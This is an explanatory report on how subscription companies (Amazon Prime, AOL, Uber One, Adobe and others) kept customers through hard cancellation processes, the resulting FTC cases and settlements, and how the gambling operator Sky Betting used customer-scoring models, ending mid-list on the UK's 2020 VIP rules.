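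In September 2020, Amazon replaced the link for declining Prime with a "No thanks" button, displayed the price outside the terms and conditions, and put "Prime" or "Free Trial" on the sign-up button. Sign-ups fell, as the employees had predicted. By November, Prime was clearly going to miss its financial goals. The FTC alleged that the Prime organization decided to restore the earlier design and that Ghani and Lindsay made the reversal permanent.

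On December 16, employees from across Amazon's subscription services, led by a Shopping Design researcher, urged Ghani to reconsider. In January 2021, Ghani wrote to Lindsay that the September changes had been close to the "minimum bar" of what they wanted to improve, but had still had "a significant negative impact". If the email is quoted fairly, Ghani was unwilling to keep the clearer page even though he considered it close to the minimum.

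Amazon made the lasting changes under regulatory pressure. Early in 2021, Lindsay told Ghani he might reach the same decision again, but noted the press coverage and the risk of regulatory action in some countries. Prime staff drafted another memo arguing against abrupt changes to sign-up because of the "shock to business performance", and the two executives approved it. On March 16, the FTC formally demanded information about how customers joined and left Prime. The agency alleged that Amazon decided to change both processes at or after a meeting on May 6.

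Amazon began work on a shorter cancellation process for the European Union that spring, and by October 2022 it had replaced several US sign-up pages. The court dated the shorter US cancellation process to March 2023 and also attributed it to regulatory pressure. The new process had two pages instead of three, but according to the FTC, cancelling still took five clicks on a computer, one fewer than before, and six on a phone. The FTC sued in June 2023.

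### Why clarity projects kept losing

The FTC alleged that Amazon judged the Prime organization substantially by the number of subscribers, and Shopping Design partly by how many customer "frustrations" it eliminated. By these measures, a change that prevented unintended sign-ups worsened the Prime organization's results and improved Shopping Design's. Shopping Design found and documented the problem but had no authority over the pages that caused it.

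Suppose, with invented figures, that a clearer button reduces sign-ups by 100,000, of which 80,000 were unintended. Shopping Design has spared 80,000 people an unwanted charge, but the Prime organization has lost 100,000 subscribers, so the project ranks below any change that adds even a handful. Employees described this problem in a 2020 memo on Prime renewals. They wrote that clarity projects reduce membership to "intentional and genuine members", which conflicts with the aim of projects meant to increase membership. As a result, clarity projects had "inevitably" fallen below the cutoff when managers ranked projects by priority.

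The way Amazon ran its experiments made this worse. According to another memo from 2020, teams tested clearer pages against the existing ones and measured the effect on sign-ups and paid members. The existing total included people who hadn't meant to join, so losing them looked like damage to the business. The memo proposed also considering members' trust and the brand's reputation. Those benefits might take years to appear, but within about two months of the September 2020 changes it was clear that Prime would miss its targets.

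Other employees objected to what the company rewarded. One wrote to Ghani that colleagues congratulated each other for changing the colour of a headline while "we are not even telling customers what they are signing up for". The FTC alleged that when designers asked Lindsay about dark patterns in sign-up, he replied that people who joined unknowingly would see what a great program Prime was and stay, so Amazon was "okay" with it. This reasoning treats retention as evidence of consent, even though people may also stay because they don't know they are members.

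If the FTC's account is right, Amazon already had a good deal of data on this problem, and better measurement would not have solved it. The company surveyed people who cancelled, kept a database of customer frustrations, and in September 2020 estimated how many subscribers were "unaware" that they had joined. The problem was therefore closer to a conflict of interest than to a mistake about what the metric meant. The managers who chose the designs had to meet a subscriber target, and the people who paid for unwanted memberships had no say in the choice.

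### Amazon's defence

Several Amazon employees testified that only a small number of customers joined unintentionally. The court also noted evidence that the company's leaders supported a "Shopper Frustration" team, which had been "very successful" at improving the customer experience. The executives testified that they worked constantly to improve the customer experience and that none of them believed the sign-up or cancellation process was deceptive. But the court also cited an internal document that described unintentional enrollment as "an unspoken cancer" the company needed to correct.

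These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If 3% of a service's 100 million members signed up unintentionally, that is a small share but three million people. The main estimates are blacked out, so the public can't tell how small the employees' number was.

Amazon also argued that its designs were common in the industry. It submitted expert evidence that shoppers understand what happens when they click an orange button beside a plain "No Thanks" link, and that other digital memberships have similar cancellation processes. This evidence is relevant because the legal test is what a reasonable consumer would understand, and people learn how familiar designs work. But a design can also be common because it makes money for every company that uses it. The evidence about "No Thanks" also doesn't cover the older wording, in which the option to refuse Prime was phrased as declining free delivery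 and the button for joining didn't always mention Prime.

Some of the sign-ups lost in each clarity test may not have been mistakes, because showing the price more prominently also puts off some people who would have tried Prime and liked it. Amazon could have better distinguished mistaken sign-ups from intended ones by counting the people in each test group who later paid for Prime without using it, but the public record doesn't show whether it did. However, the court concluded that Lindsay knew that changes to the sign-up button reduced the number of people enrolled without their consent.

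### What the court decided

On September 17, 2025, the court granted the FTC part of what it asked for and denied Amazon's motions.

| Question | Decision |
|---|---|
| Does ROSCA, the law on online negative options, cover Prime? | Yes |
| Did Amazon obtain billing information before disclosing Prime's terms? | Yes, in violation of ROSCA |
| Were the terms clear and conspicuous? | Left to a jury |
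| Did shoppers give express informed consent? | Left to a jury |
| Did Amazon provide a simple way to cancel? | Left to a jury |
| Would Lindsay and Ghani be personally liable for violations by Amazon? | Yes |
| Would Grandinetti be? | Left to a jury |
| Did Amazon know enough to owe civil penalties? | Left to a jury |

The court found one violation. Amazon took or already held a shopper's payment details before it displayed the terms of Prime, but the statute requires the terms to come first. Amazon argued that it complied because it disclosed the terms before getting consent to use the stored details, but the court held that the text of the law didn't allow that reading.

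No court has ruled that Iliad was illegal. The court adopted Amazon's proposed definition of "simple" as "readily understood or performed" and concluded that a reasonable jury could decide either way. It also rejected Amazon's argument that ROSCA is unconstitutionally vague, noting that the company had earlier called the law a "clear statute".

The ruling on the executives may matter more to managers at other companies. To hold each executive liable, the FTC had to show that he took part in the unlawful practices or had authority to control them, and that he knew of the deception, was recklessly indifferent to it, or deliberately avoided learning about it. The FTC didn't have to prove that he intended to defraud anyone. The court found that Lindsay and Ghani met this test because they had authority over how customers joined and left Prime and had repeatedly received reports of customers'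 problems. Lindsay could be held liable from 2017 and Ghani from October 2019, but only if the FTC established that Amazon had broken the law.

The two men argued that many teams shared authority over Prime, but the court said the FTC didn't need to show that either had sole control. The court also rejected their argument that they hadn't been in charge when Amazon created the processes. By this reasoning, an executive who inherits a harmful design and keeps it for years after reading the complaints can't escape liability by blaming whoever built it.

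### The settlement

Eight days later, Amazon, Lindsay and Ghani settled with the FTC for $2.5 billion. Grandinetti was not one of the settling defendants. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2025) required Amazon alone to pay a civil penalty of $1 billion and put $1.5 billion into a fund for customers. The three settling defendants neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations, except where the order states otherwise. The total is about a tenth of Prime's annual revenue from membership fees, which the FTC put at $25 billion, so it is unclear whether the settlement will deter anyone.

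The order is specific about sign-up. Amazon must:

- give shoppers a clear way to decline, without wording such as "no thanks, I don't want free shipping";
- mention Prime on the button for joining;
- remove the "double-stacked" sign-up button, in which a second box sat beneath the orange one;
- show the price and the fact that the membership renews on the sign-up page.

The order is looser about cancellation, which must not be "difficult, costly, confusing, or time consuming" and must be available through the same medium the customer used to join. It sets no maximum number of pages or clicks and does not ban offers meant to change a member's mind. It also does not require Amazon to change how it judges the Prime organization's performance, so the incentive that the FTC blamed for the problem could remain. The terms bind Amazon for ten years and the two executives for three.

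Automatic refunds under the order depended on how much people had used Prime. Customers qualified if they had joined through one of the disputed sign-up pages between June 2019 and June 2025 and had used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period after joining. Others, including people who had tried and failed to cancel, could file a claim if they had used no more than ten. Low use is an imperfect sign that someone didn't want a membership. It misses people who joined by accident and then used the free delivery because they were paying for it anyway.

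The order originally capped each refund at $51, less than four months of Prime at $14.99 a month. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrollment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million consumers, and described the fund as full relief for them. An equal split of the $1.5 billion would give each about $43. Lake reports in *Amazon is cutting checks to millions of customers* that a revised order later raised the maximum to $200 and made all remaining payments automatic. The FTC announced additional payments in September 2026.

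### Managers, tests and personalization

Software decided some of what shoppers saw. The court quoted a description of the checkout page as "personalized based on a variety of factors unique to that customer", such as earlier interactions with Amazon and the items in the cart. Neither the complaint nor the ruling explains how the personalization worked. It could have involved a learned model or rules written by staff.

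The FTC's case, however, was mainly about wording and layout, which people designed. The agency alleged that the Prime organization regularly tested new versions of its sign-up pages, but that executives made the important decisions in meetings, where they had the test results. According to the FTC, employees repeatedly explained to executives why the pages worked, and the executives kept choosing the ones that brought in more members. An algorithm rewarded for sign-ups might have settled on the same orange button without anyone understanding why it worked.

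In the 2021 memo, Prime staff asked whether Amazon should simplify Iliad for some members who tried to cancel "while taking others through a longer path" to persuade them to stay. Amazon could have used a churn or uplift model to choose the path for each member. The FTC did not allege that Amazon adopted the idea.

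## Other subscription cases, from AOL to Uber One

Regulators accused other subscription companies, both before and after the Amazon case, of keeping customers against their will. The alleged practices were similar across dial-up internet, children's lessons, dating and ride-hailing, though in one of the earliest cases they didn't depend on software.

### AOL's bonuses for saves

In the early 2000s, people who wanted to leave AOL, then one of the largest US internet providers, had to phone the company. About 300 New York subscribers complained that AOL had ignored their requests and kept billing them, and state Attorney General Eliot Spitzer's office investigated. According to Out-Law, the office concluded that call-centre employees could earn bonuses worth tens of thousands of dollars if they "saved", or retained, half of the people who called to cancel. In many instances, employees retained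 customers against their wishes or without their consent.

A bonus for reaching a threshold gives employees an especially strong reason to cheat when they are just below it. If the bonus requires 200 saves in a month and an employee has persuaded 190 customers to stay after 400 cancellation calls, the next ten saves are worth the whole bonus. Leaving ten accounts open despite requests to cancel is easier than persuading ten annoyed customers to stay, and both count as saves. The adversarial form of Goodhart's law can therefore arise in an ordinary call center that pays bonuses for meeting a target.

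AOL settled in August 2005 without admitting wrongdoing. It paid $1.25 million in penalties and costs, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2007). It also agreed to let an outside monitor verify cancellations and to refund up to four months of charges to New Yorkers who claimed it had ignored their cancellation requests, CBS News reported. Unlike the Amazon settlement, AOL's also addressed the incentive itself. The company had 60 days to end bonuses based on minimum save rates, and it planned to make the changes nationwide, according to Chief Marketer's *AOL's Settlement With Eliot Spitzer*.

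It is less clear how well they worked. Less than a year later, Spitzer suspected that AOL was breaking the agreement and asked for more information, according to BetaNews' *Eliot Spitzer 'Concerned' With AOL* (2006). A New York resident reportedly couldn't get an employee to cancel his membership. In July 2007, AOL agreed to a $3 million settlement with 48 states and the District of Columbia. The Arizona Attorney General's *Terry Goddard Announces $3 Million Settlement with America Online* (2007) again describes bonuses for employees who retained a certain number of customers, but doesn't date them. They may have been the same bonuses that AOL had promised to end, so the second settlement doesn't prove that AOL broke its promise.

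Many AOL customers who already had high-speed internet at home kept paying because they didn't want to lose their email accounts. Redmond Channel Partner reported that AOL removed this reason to stay when it made email free. Retention was a poor measure of whether these customers liked the internet service, even though nobody had deceived them or ignored their calls.

### Pages, phone calls and ignored requests

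After ROSCA took effect in 2010, the FTC brought similar cases against companies that sold subscriptions online. Age of Learning, which runs the children's education site ABCmouse, had promised "Easy Cancellation". In 2020, the FTC alleged that parents had to get through several pages of prompts and offers, and that some left the process believing they had cancelled. The company paid $10 million to settle. The cancellation process resembled Amazon's Iliad, though ABCmouse was a much smaller service.

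Customers of Vonage, an internet phone company, could sign up online. The FTC alleged in 2022 that they could cancel only by speaking to a retention agent by phone, during limited hours, and that the number was hard to find. Some customers also faced termination fees that Vonage hadn't clearly disclosed. The company agreed to pay $100 million. A phone call gives a company a chance to fix a customer's problem, which a web page often can't do, but this doesn't justify requiring a call from customers who have no problem to fix.

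In 2025, the FTC alleged that Chegg, a homework-help service, made its cancellation option hard to find and kept charging nearly 200,000 people who had asked to cancel. Chegg paid $7.5 million. When a company doesn't act on a cancellation request, the cause could be a retention strategy or a neglected billing fault. Either way, the company records a retained customer, and it has less reason to look for a fault that increases its revenue than for one that reduces it.

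Match, the dating company, settled for $14 million in 2025 after fighting the FTC for six years. The agency alleged that members had to get through a long cancellation process that included a survey and an offer to stay. According to the agency's 2019 complaint, Match employees had described the process as hard to find, tedious and confusing, and knew that members often thought they had cancelled when they hadn't. The employees' statements are stronger evidence than customer complaints alone, because they show that people inside the company understood why customers were being charged.

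Match's case also included an automated practice, although it concerned sign-ups rather than retention. The FTC alleged that Match told people with free accounts that someone was interested in them, even when its fraud checks had flagged the other person's account. Match's analysis reportedly found that, over about two years, nearly 500,000 people subscribed within 24 hours of receiving such a notice. A court dismissed this part of the case in 2022. Even if the count is right, some of these people might have subscribed anyway, and Match had no comparison group without the notices to estimate how many.

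In 2025, Cleo AI, which offers cash advances through an app, agreed to pay $17 million. The FTC alleged, among other things, that subscribers who still owed money on an advance couldn't cancel until they had repaid it. This was a fixed rule that didn't require predicting who was likely to leave.

None of these five companies admitted wrongdoing.

### Adobe's termination fee

In June 2024, the US government sued Adobe, which makes Photoshop and other design software, and two of its executives over an early termination fee. In *United States Files Complaint Against Adobe and Two Adobe Executives*, the Justice Department accused the company of hiding the fee and imposing it on millions of subscribers. The fee applied to annual plans paid monthly, and was half the remaining payments if a customer cancelled in the first year. Someone who left a $60-a-month plan after four months would owe half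 of the remaining $480, or $240.

Such a fee isn't necessarily unfair, since customers who understand the terms may prefer to commit to a year in return for a lower monthly price. But customers who don't know about the fee can't consider it when deciding whether to join, and discovering it in the cancellation process can stop them from leaving. The Justice Department also alleged that Adobe put unnecessary steps, delays, unsolicited offers and warnings in the way of customers trying to cancel.

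The government's complaint quoted an Adobe executive who compared the termination fees to heroin for Adobe. The remark suggests that the executive thought the company had come to depend on the money, but it doesn't show how much of that money came from people who had misunderstood their plans.

In March 2026, Adobe agreed to pay a $75 million civil fine and provide $75 million in free services, according to Inside Retail's *'Resistance and delay'*. The settlement needed court approval. Adobe denied wrongdoing and said it had made signing up and cancelling simpler and more transparent in recent years. ARY News' *Adobe pays $75 million to settle US lawsuit over termination fees* reports that subscriptions made up 97% of Adobe's $6.4 billion in revenue in the most recent quarter. At that rate, Adobe takes in $75 million in a little over a day. The free services may cost Adobe much less than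 $75 million to provide, and could bring back some former customers.

### How Uber One members cancelled

The Uber case is ongoing, and its public documents are more detailed than those from most of the settlements. Uber One costs $9.99 a month or $96 a year and offers discounts on rides and food deliveries. The FTC sued Uber in April 2025, and 21 states and the District of Columbia joined that December. The FTC's *Second Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in May, alleges that Uber had enrolled more than 28.7 million people by September 2024 and that the subscriptions accounted for about $935 million in revenue over two years. The public version redacts some internal figures.

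People could join Uber One while booking a ride. A checkbox offered a discount on the trip with a free trial, and ticking it opened a screen with a large "Start saving" button. The other choice was "Cancel", which a passenger in a hurry might think would cancel the ride. Anyone who had paid for a trip before didn't need to enter card details, because Uber already had them.

Leaving took at least 12 actions on 7 screens, by the FTC's count. The member had to:

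1. open the account page from the app's home screen;
2. scroll down and choose "Uber One";
3. scroll down again and choose "Manage membership";
4. scroll down a third time and choose "End membership", the first mention of leaving;
5. answer a survey about why they wanted to leave;
6. decline to pause the membership for a month;
7. decline a discount by choosing "End Uber One".

On the survey screen, the button to continue cancelling was above the one to keep the membership. On the next screen, that button was at the bottom, with "Pause Uber One" above it. Someone who tapped the same place twice would pause the membership instead of cancelling it, and Uber would start charging them again after a month.

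The FTC's figure of 12 for Uber includes scrolling, so it isn't directly comparable with the six clicks counted for Amazon. The process described in the Uber complaint involves eight taps, the same number the FTC counted for cancelling Prime on a phone. The ordinary route was therefore roughly as long as Iliad, and the more unusual allegations concern people who tried to leave just before a payment.

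### The last 48 hours

For a significant part of the period covered by the lawsuit, the "End membership" button disappeared in the 48 hours before a member's billing date. At other times, members could start cancelling but ended up at a screen with a message that they could save $25 a month by staying. The only button was "Close", which in many cases sent them back to an earlier survey, and some customers described being stuck in a loop.

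The small print on that screen said to contact support. The FTC alleges that for most of the period Uber didn't explain how, and added the information only after learning of the agency's investigation. A member had to go through several help pages, type a request, return to the help page and find a chat window that hadn't been there before. The whole process could take 23 screens and 32 actions, including one pass through the loop.

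That widely reported total applies to a person who tries the ordinary route, fails and then finds support. A footnote in the complaint gives a shorter route of 10 screens and 14 actions for someone who goes straight to the help page. The FTC argues that few people would have found it, because Uber's only cancellation instructions sent them to the ordinary route first. The figure of 23 is therefore fair for a bad case, but not every member faced it, even in the last 48 hours.

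Delays in cancelling may have cost customers more than the extra screens did. Uber allegedly charged people 24 to 48 hours before the billing date it had given them, and its support staff could take up to a day to reply. One customer asked to cancel at about 11:45 one morning in June and got a reply at 9:59 the next morning. Uber had cancelled the automatic renewal, but the customer still had to pay for another month.

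Free trials made this more likely. Since 2022, people who cancelled a trial early had lost their benefits at once, while paying members kept theirs until the end of the period they had paid for. For example, a customer who cancelled a 30-day trial of free deliveries on day 10 would give up 20 days of them, so waiting until day 29 seems sensible. By then, Uber may already have charged for the first month. Together, these rules encourage people to cancel when cancelling is hardest, even though each rule might look reasonable to the team responsible for it.

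The FTC quoted Uber's internal reasons for the trial rule, which were to "minimize the number of early quitters" and make early cancellations less likely. Uber could still defend the rule as a way to avoid giving discounts to people who have decided not to join. But the quoted reasons are the clearest evidence in the complaint that Uber designed part of the membership to reduce churn without making it more useful to customers.

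The reason for the 48-hour rule is less certain. An employee warned in August 2023 that Uber might be unable to cancel a membership if the payment was pending, which suggests there was at least some technical difficulty. That could explain why a late request needed extra work, but not why Uber took the money before the date it had promised, or why it refused refunds to some customers who wrote in before that date. According to an internal document from November 2023, the policy caused frustration "due to lack of transparency" and led many users to contact support, so at least some employees understood the problem by then.

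### The $1 test

Uber also tested reducing the price to $1 for people who were cancelling, and only 15% were willing to keep their membership. The FTC argues that the other 85% didn't think the benefits were worth even $1.

The complaint doesn't say when Uber ran the test, how many people took part or how long the price would have stayed at $1. Some may have refused because they expected to pay $9.99 later and didn't want to go through cancellation again. Others may not have read the offer. But if most of them had found the membership only a little too expensive, a 90% discount should have persuaded more than 15% to stay.

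The result also helps distinguish customers kept by a better deal from those kept by a delay. The 15% who accepted the better deal may well have been glad to get it. If a delay keeps one of the others subscribed for another month, Uber receives $9.99 from someone who would probably have refused to pay $1.

The complaint also cites figures, now blacked out, for people who cancelled without using any benefits in their last month (or last year, if they paid annually) and for people who never used the membership at all. These figures would show how often departing members had paid for benefits they hadn't used, but not how many had tried to cancel earlier.

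### Uber's answer and the state of the case

Uber denies signing up or charging people without consent. In April 2025, the company said that members can "now" cancel in the app at any time and that most do so in 20 seconds or less (Levine, 2026, *Uber One Class Action and FTC Lawsuit Over Sign-Ups*).

Both that statement and the main allegations could be true. The word "now" leaves open what happened before. The last 48 hours also make up only about 7% of a monthly billing cycle, so most people might cancel quickly even if everyone in that window struggled. That window could account for more than 7% of cancellations, though, because people are likely to think about a subscription when a payment is due.

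Coniglio and Nicastro (2026), in *The FTC's Weak Case Against Uber One Could Cost Consumers*, defend Uber on behalf of a technology policy think tank. They point out that the sign-up page stated the price, the monthly renewal and the need to cancel up to 48 hours before the billing date. They also argue that an FTC letter asking about subscriptions doesn't show that a company knew it was breaking the law, since the agency sends many such letters. Both points are reasonable. They are less convincing when they treat growth from 6 million members in December 2021 to 50 million in March 2026 as a sign that Uber One is good for consumers, because membership would also grow if people joined by mistake or couldn't leave.

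Judge Jon Tigar decided which claims against Uber could proceed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (2026), issued in April. He did not decide whether the claims were true, because he had to assume that the facts alleged in an earlier version of the complaint were correct. He dismissed the claim that Uber had misled people about free delivery, because it had promised this only on "eligible" orders. He allowed the claims about cancellation, billing dates and consent to continue. He wrote that telling customers to cancel "in the app" gave them little guidance because the button was so hard to find, and that it was inaccurate for the last 48 hours, when only a support agent could cancel a membership.

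One of the claims against Uber closely resembles the only violation the court found in the Amazon case. Uber had card details for nearly all its customers before it showed them the terms of Uber One. This claim could succeed even if a jury decided that cancelling was simple, so an FTC victory on it alone would be little evidence that Uber had trapped its members.

Tigar also dismissed the states' own claims but let them try again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Unable to Toss All of FTC's Subscription Cancellation Suit* (2026). The states then filed the May complaint. More internal evidence may emerge from discovery. *Uber Must Fork Over Internal Docs In FTC Subscription Fight* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over numerous documents, after the FTC complained of receiving only 72. In June, the judge refused to give Uber more time to provide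 data and said it had been in "nonstop violation" of an April deadline, according to *Judge Pans Uber's 'Nonstop' Discovery Violation In FTC Fight* (Atkins, 2026).

The court has moved the trial from February 2027 to September 20, 2027. Levine reports that the two sides have a settlement conference on January 26 and that a customer filed a separate proposed class action in October 2026.

### What each company measured

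AOL's bonus rule shows exactly what the company rewarded. In several later cases, regulators described the obstacles customers faced in detail, but the public evidence shows little about how managers chose those obstacles or which metric they wanted to improve.

| Company | Documented metric | Alleged obstacle | Evidence of knowledge | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | Share of callers saved | Staff ignored or resisted requests | The bonus rules and customer complaints | Settled in 2005 and 2007 |
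| ABCmouse | Unclear | Several pages of prompts and offers | Customer complaints | Settled in 2020 |
| Vonage | Unclear | Compulsory phone call; undisclosed fees | Customer complaints | Settled in 2022 |
| Chegg | Unclear | Hidden option; continued charges | Requests the company had received | Settled in 2025 |
| Match | Sign-ups within 24 hours of a notice | Long, confusing process | Employees' descriptions of the process | Settled in 2025 |
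| Adobe | Unclear | Hidden termination fee; extra steps | Executive's remark about the fees | Settlement announced in 2026 |
| Uber | Early cancellations; response to a $1 offer | Extra screens, missing button, early charges | Internal documents and employee warnings | Allegations; trial due in 2027 |

The public evidence doesn't show that any of these companies used a churn model to choose which customers faced an obstacle. AOL's system depended on people and bonuses. Uber's app did treat members differently, but the complaint describes simple rules that don't require predicting who will leave. The screens a member saw depended on their answers to the survey and whether a payment was due in less than 48 hours, and one screen displayed how much that member had supposedly saved.

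The Match case comes closest to documented automated targeting, because the company's system sent notices in response to activity on individual accounts. But those notices were meant to sell subscriptions, and a rule could have triggered them without a learned model.

The complaints don't mention churn models, but the companies may still have used them, for example to select the discount offered in a cancellation flow. To win under ROSCA, the FTC has to show that a company failed to provide a simple way to cancel. It doesn't have to explain how the company chose who would see a particular offer, so its lawyers have little reason to look into this. Still, the cases aren't evidence that learned models caused the harm, and the AOL case shows that companies could cause it without them.

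### Why lawsuits can't show how common the problem is

These companies aren't a random sample of subscription businesses, so the cases don't show how common such practices are. The FTC files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law or is about to, and thinks a case would be in the public interest. It therefore tends to sue where the evidence looks strong. If 1,000 companies sold subscriptions and the agency sued the 12 with the worst records, all 12 might have trapped their customers whether the number of offenders was 50 or 500.

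Large companies are also more likely to attract regulators' attention. AOL had 1.9 million subscribers in New York, so the 300 complaints that led to Spitzer's investigation came from about one in 6,300 subscribers. At the same rate, a company with 20 million subscribers would receive more than 3,000 complaints and one with 20,000 would receive three. The smaller company could treat its customers much worse before a regulator noticed. Complaints also miss people who never check their bank statements, and these people may keep paying the longest.

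The internal documents are also a selective sample. Investigators can demand emails from companies they already suspect, and their lawyers quote the most damaging ones. Nobody has a comparable set from companies that were never investigated. An email approving a manager's request for a simpler cancellation page is unlikely to appear in a lawsuit, so the public record probably makes such decisions look rarer than they are.

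Settlements then leave much of the evidence untested. A company may settle because it expects to lose, but it may also want to avoid legal costs, bad publicity and a small risk of an enormous penalty. Coniglio and Nicastro cite estimates that the penalties sought from Uber could reach billions or even tens of billions of dollars. A company with a good defence might still settle to avoid that risk. The agency may also accept less than it could win, for example to get refunds to customers sooner. The size of a settlement is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a company did.

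This selection matters less for understanding how the harm occurs. One well-documented case, the AOL investigation, is enough to establish that a bonus for saves can reward employees for ignoring customers. Similar accounts from unrelated businesses make it unlikely that Amazon's problems were unique, but they don't show what share of subscription companies behave this way, or how many of the customers counted as retained wanted to leave. If the Uber case reaches trial, it will be the first of these seven in which the accusations about cancellation are decided on evidence from both sides.

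## Gambling companies: customer models and targeted offers

Court documents and former customers' data files describe how one British gambling operator, Sky Betting and Gaming, scored its customers and marketed to them. They are better evidence of a company using a learned model to choose which customers to pursue than the subscription cases, none of which shows this. A gambler can also lose more than a subscriber, up to all their savings and whatever they can borrow.

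### How an operator scores its customers

An online operator can record every deposit, bet and visit. According to Computer Weekly's *High Court*, Sky Betting kept about 500 behavioural data points on each customer and updated them continuously. It used data on customers' behaviour in propensity models, which estimate how likely someone is to take a given action. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* describes a model that predicted which bingo players would try side games. Another model flagged "abnormally high activity customers" on a particular game so the company could improve its offers to them.

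To decide whom to contact, an operator also needs to estimate how much a customer is worth and whether they have left. If it compares each absence with the customer's usual gap between bets, it will flag a daily bettor as possibly gone after two days away, but not someone who bets once a month. This method therefore flags the most frequent gamblers soonest, including those trying to quit.

Suppose a model predicts a lapsed customer would be worth $1,500 if they returned. An email that raises the chance of their return by one percentage point is worth $15 to the company and costs almost nothing to send. The company then uses the customer's response as data for its next decision, a process the High Court described as "something of a continuous feedback loop".

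Many operators have run VIP schemes that offer their most valuable customers tailored bonuses, gifts, hospitality and preferential service, often through a personal account manager. One gambler told the BBC that after a single day offline, "they were quickly on the phone or sending me an email".

### Why the best customers may be the ones being harmed

A small share of customers provides much of the industry's money. In early 2020, Great Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission, released figures on VIPs from nine unnamed online operators, according to Racing Post's *Bookmakers could face ban on VIP status for big-spending customers*. In an analysis published by SBC News (2020), VIPs averaged about 3% of customers and 34% of deposits. At those rates, a VIP deposits on average about 17 times as much as another customer. Deposits aren't the same as losses, because customers can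 withdraw money.

A House of Lords report attributed 60% of the industry's profits to the 5% of customers who were problem gamblers or at risk of becoming problem gamblers. If an operator with 10,000 customers and £1 million in profit fit this pattern, the 500 customers in that group would bring in an average of £1,200 each, and the other 9,500 about £42 each. A model that ranked customers by expected profit would put many of the 500 near the top, even if it had no information about anyone's health or finances.

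A customer's high value to the company is still weak evidence that they have a gambling problem. SBC News reported that 8% of the VIPs who had taken a screening test were problem gamblers, 11 times the rate in the wider population. The sample was small, and VIPs who took the test may differ from those who didn't. But if the figure is roughly right, most VIPs were not problem gamblers, and some could presumably afford their losses.

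### What one former customer's data showed

In March 2021, the New York Times reported on a man it called Gregg, who had used data protection law to obtain his records from the betting app Sky Bet and its data providers. The article, reprinted by Jordan News as *What a gambling app knows about you*, says he lost nearly $15,000 in nine months and already had loans of more than $70,000. He stopped gambling in late 2018.

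The company's software then counted Gregg's recovery as a lost sale and labelled him a customer to "win back". A model estimated that he would be worth about $1,500 if he started gambling again. Other software flagged him as likely to open an email promoting a chance to win more than $40,000 on slots, and he received it.

The records also included a 34-page financial history from a credit-checking company and a spreadsheet of nearly 19,000 fields from Iovation, which tracked the devices he used. These records provide little evidence about marketing. Sky Bet told the BBC that it used Iovation's data to prevent fraud and that the files included information it could not access.

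The BBC's *Gambling apps* reports that Signal, a company that profiled customers for marketing, held 166 fields of data on a former Sky Bet customer called James. The fields included his classification as a high-value customer, a record that he chased his losses, and the share of emails he opened. Chasing losses is a common sign of problem gambling, so the marketing profile contained evidence of vulnerability. The BBC's report doesn't show that Sky Bet could see the field about chasing losses or used it to select him for offers.

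### The High Court's account of the marketing

A fuller account came from a lawsuit by a recovering gambler whom the courts call RTM. The law firm AWO represented him and had also helped James, but it is unclear from the press reports whether Gregg, James and RTM are the same person. RTM's claim covered roughly 2017 to early 2019. In January 2025, Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled in his favour in *RTM v Bonne Terre*. Bonne Terre is one of the companies behind Sky Betting.

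A gambling company sent a customer known as RTM an average of two marketing emails a day, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025). The company's models had identified him as a high-value customer. The company also had a system for stopping marketing to people at high risk of harm. The Guardian reported that RTM was spending all his wages, but the system never rated his risk high enough to stop the marketing.

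The judge explained that the financial triggers were "beyond the realistically possible reach" of a man of his means. As an invented example, suppose a company stops marketing to anyone who loses £5,000 in a month. A man who takes home £1,800 a month and borrows another £700 could lose all of it every month and still get offers. A limit of a quarter of take-home pay would stop the offers once he had lost £450, but the company would need to know his income. That check would require the kind of financial records that alarmed Gregg.

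Sky Betting's witnesses accepted that some of the customers most attractive to its marketing team might also be those most at risk. The company had one system for finding valuable customers and another for protecting vulnerable ones, and only the first identified RTM. Models scored him, but people presumably decided how much a customer had to lose before the marketing stopped.

### Consent, and the appeal

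The legal question was whether RTM had consented to the marketing and the tracking. He had clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner. According to the company's records, in April 2018 he also ticked boxes saying he had read and accepted its new terms and privacy notice, and he chose to keep his marketing preferences. He said he hadn't read the notice.

Collins Rice asked what RTM had actually understood and wanted, how freely he had made his choices, and whether the company could prove his consent. She accepted that customers may choose not to read a notice and still be bound by it. But she found that RTM's gambling problem had impaired that choice too, because he clicked to get on with gambling. His consent therefore did not meet the legal standard, which made the marketing unlawful. She described the decision as possibly "a fine balance" and limited the ruling to his case.

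In April 2026, the Court of Appeal overturned the ruling on all five grounds of appeal (*RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*, 2026). It held that consent is judged objectively. A company must show that the customer took a clear action, such as ticking a box, and that the resulting consent was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, but it doesn't have to prove what was in the customer's mind. Otherwise, the court reasoned, no company could design a system that reliably complied, because any customer might have an addiction the company couldn't detect.

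The court also held that Collins Rice had decided the case on a theory that RTM had not put forward and Sky Betting had not had a fair chance to answer. It corrected her account of the technology too. Sky Betting had used cookie data for advertisements on other websites, but there was no evidence that it had used that data for the emails and calls RTM complained about. It built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions, so limiting cookies would have done little to stop this kind of targeting.

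Sky Betting itself had suggested that consent might fail if a company knew, or should have known, that a customer was a problem gambler. The Court of Appeal rejected this too, but said that marketing to such a customer might be unfair under data protection law even with consent. Including what a company should have known matters because companies would benefit from not checking if only actual knowledge were penalized. Collins Rice had made no finding that Sky Betting had grounds to know about RTM's problem.

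For now, English law treats a compulsive gambler's click to consent much as it treats anyone else's. The Court of Appeal didn't dispute that the company had labelled RTM high-value or that its safeguards had failed to flag him, and his claims of unfairness remain undecided. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026), he received partial permission for a further appeal on September 28, 2026.

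### VIP schemes before and after the 2020 rules

The Gambling Commission had already acted against the most personal form of this marketing. Seven in ten of its enforcement cases against online operators had involved VIPs or other very large spenders. In Gambling Commission's *New rules to stamp out irresponsible ‘VIP customer’ practices* (2020), it required operators to do the following from October 31, 2020, before making anyone a VIP:

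- establish that the customer could afford the spending;
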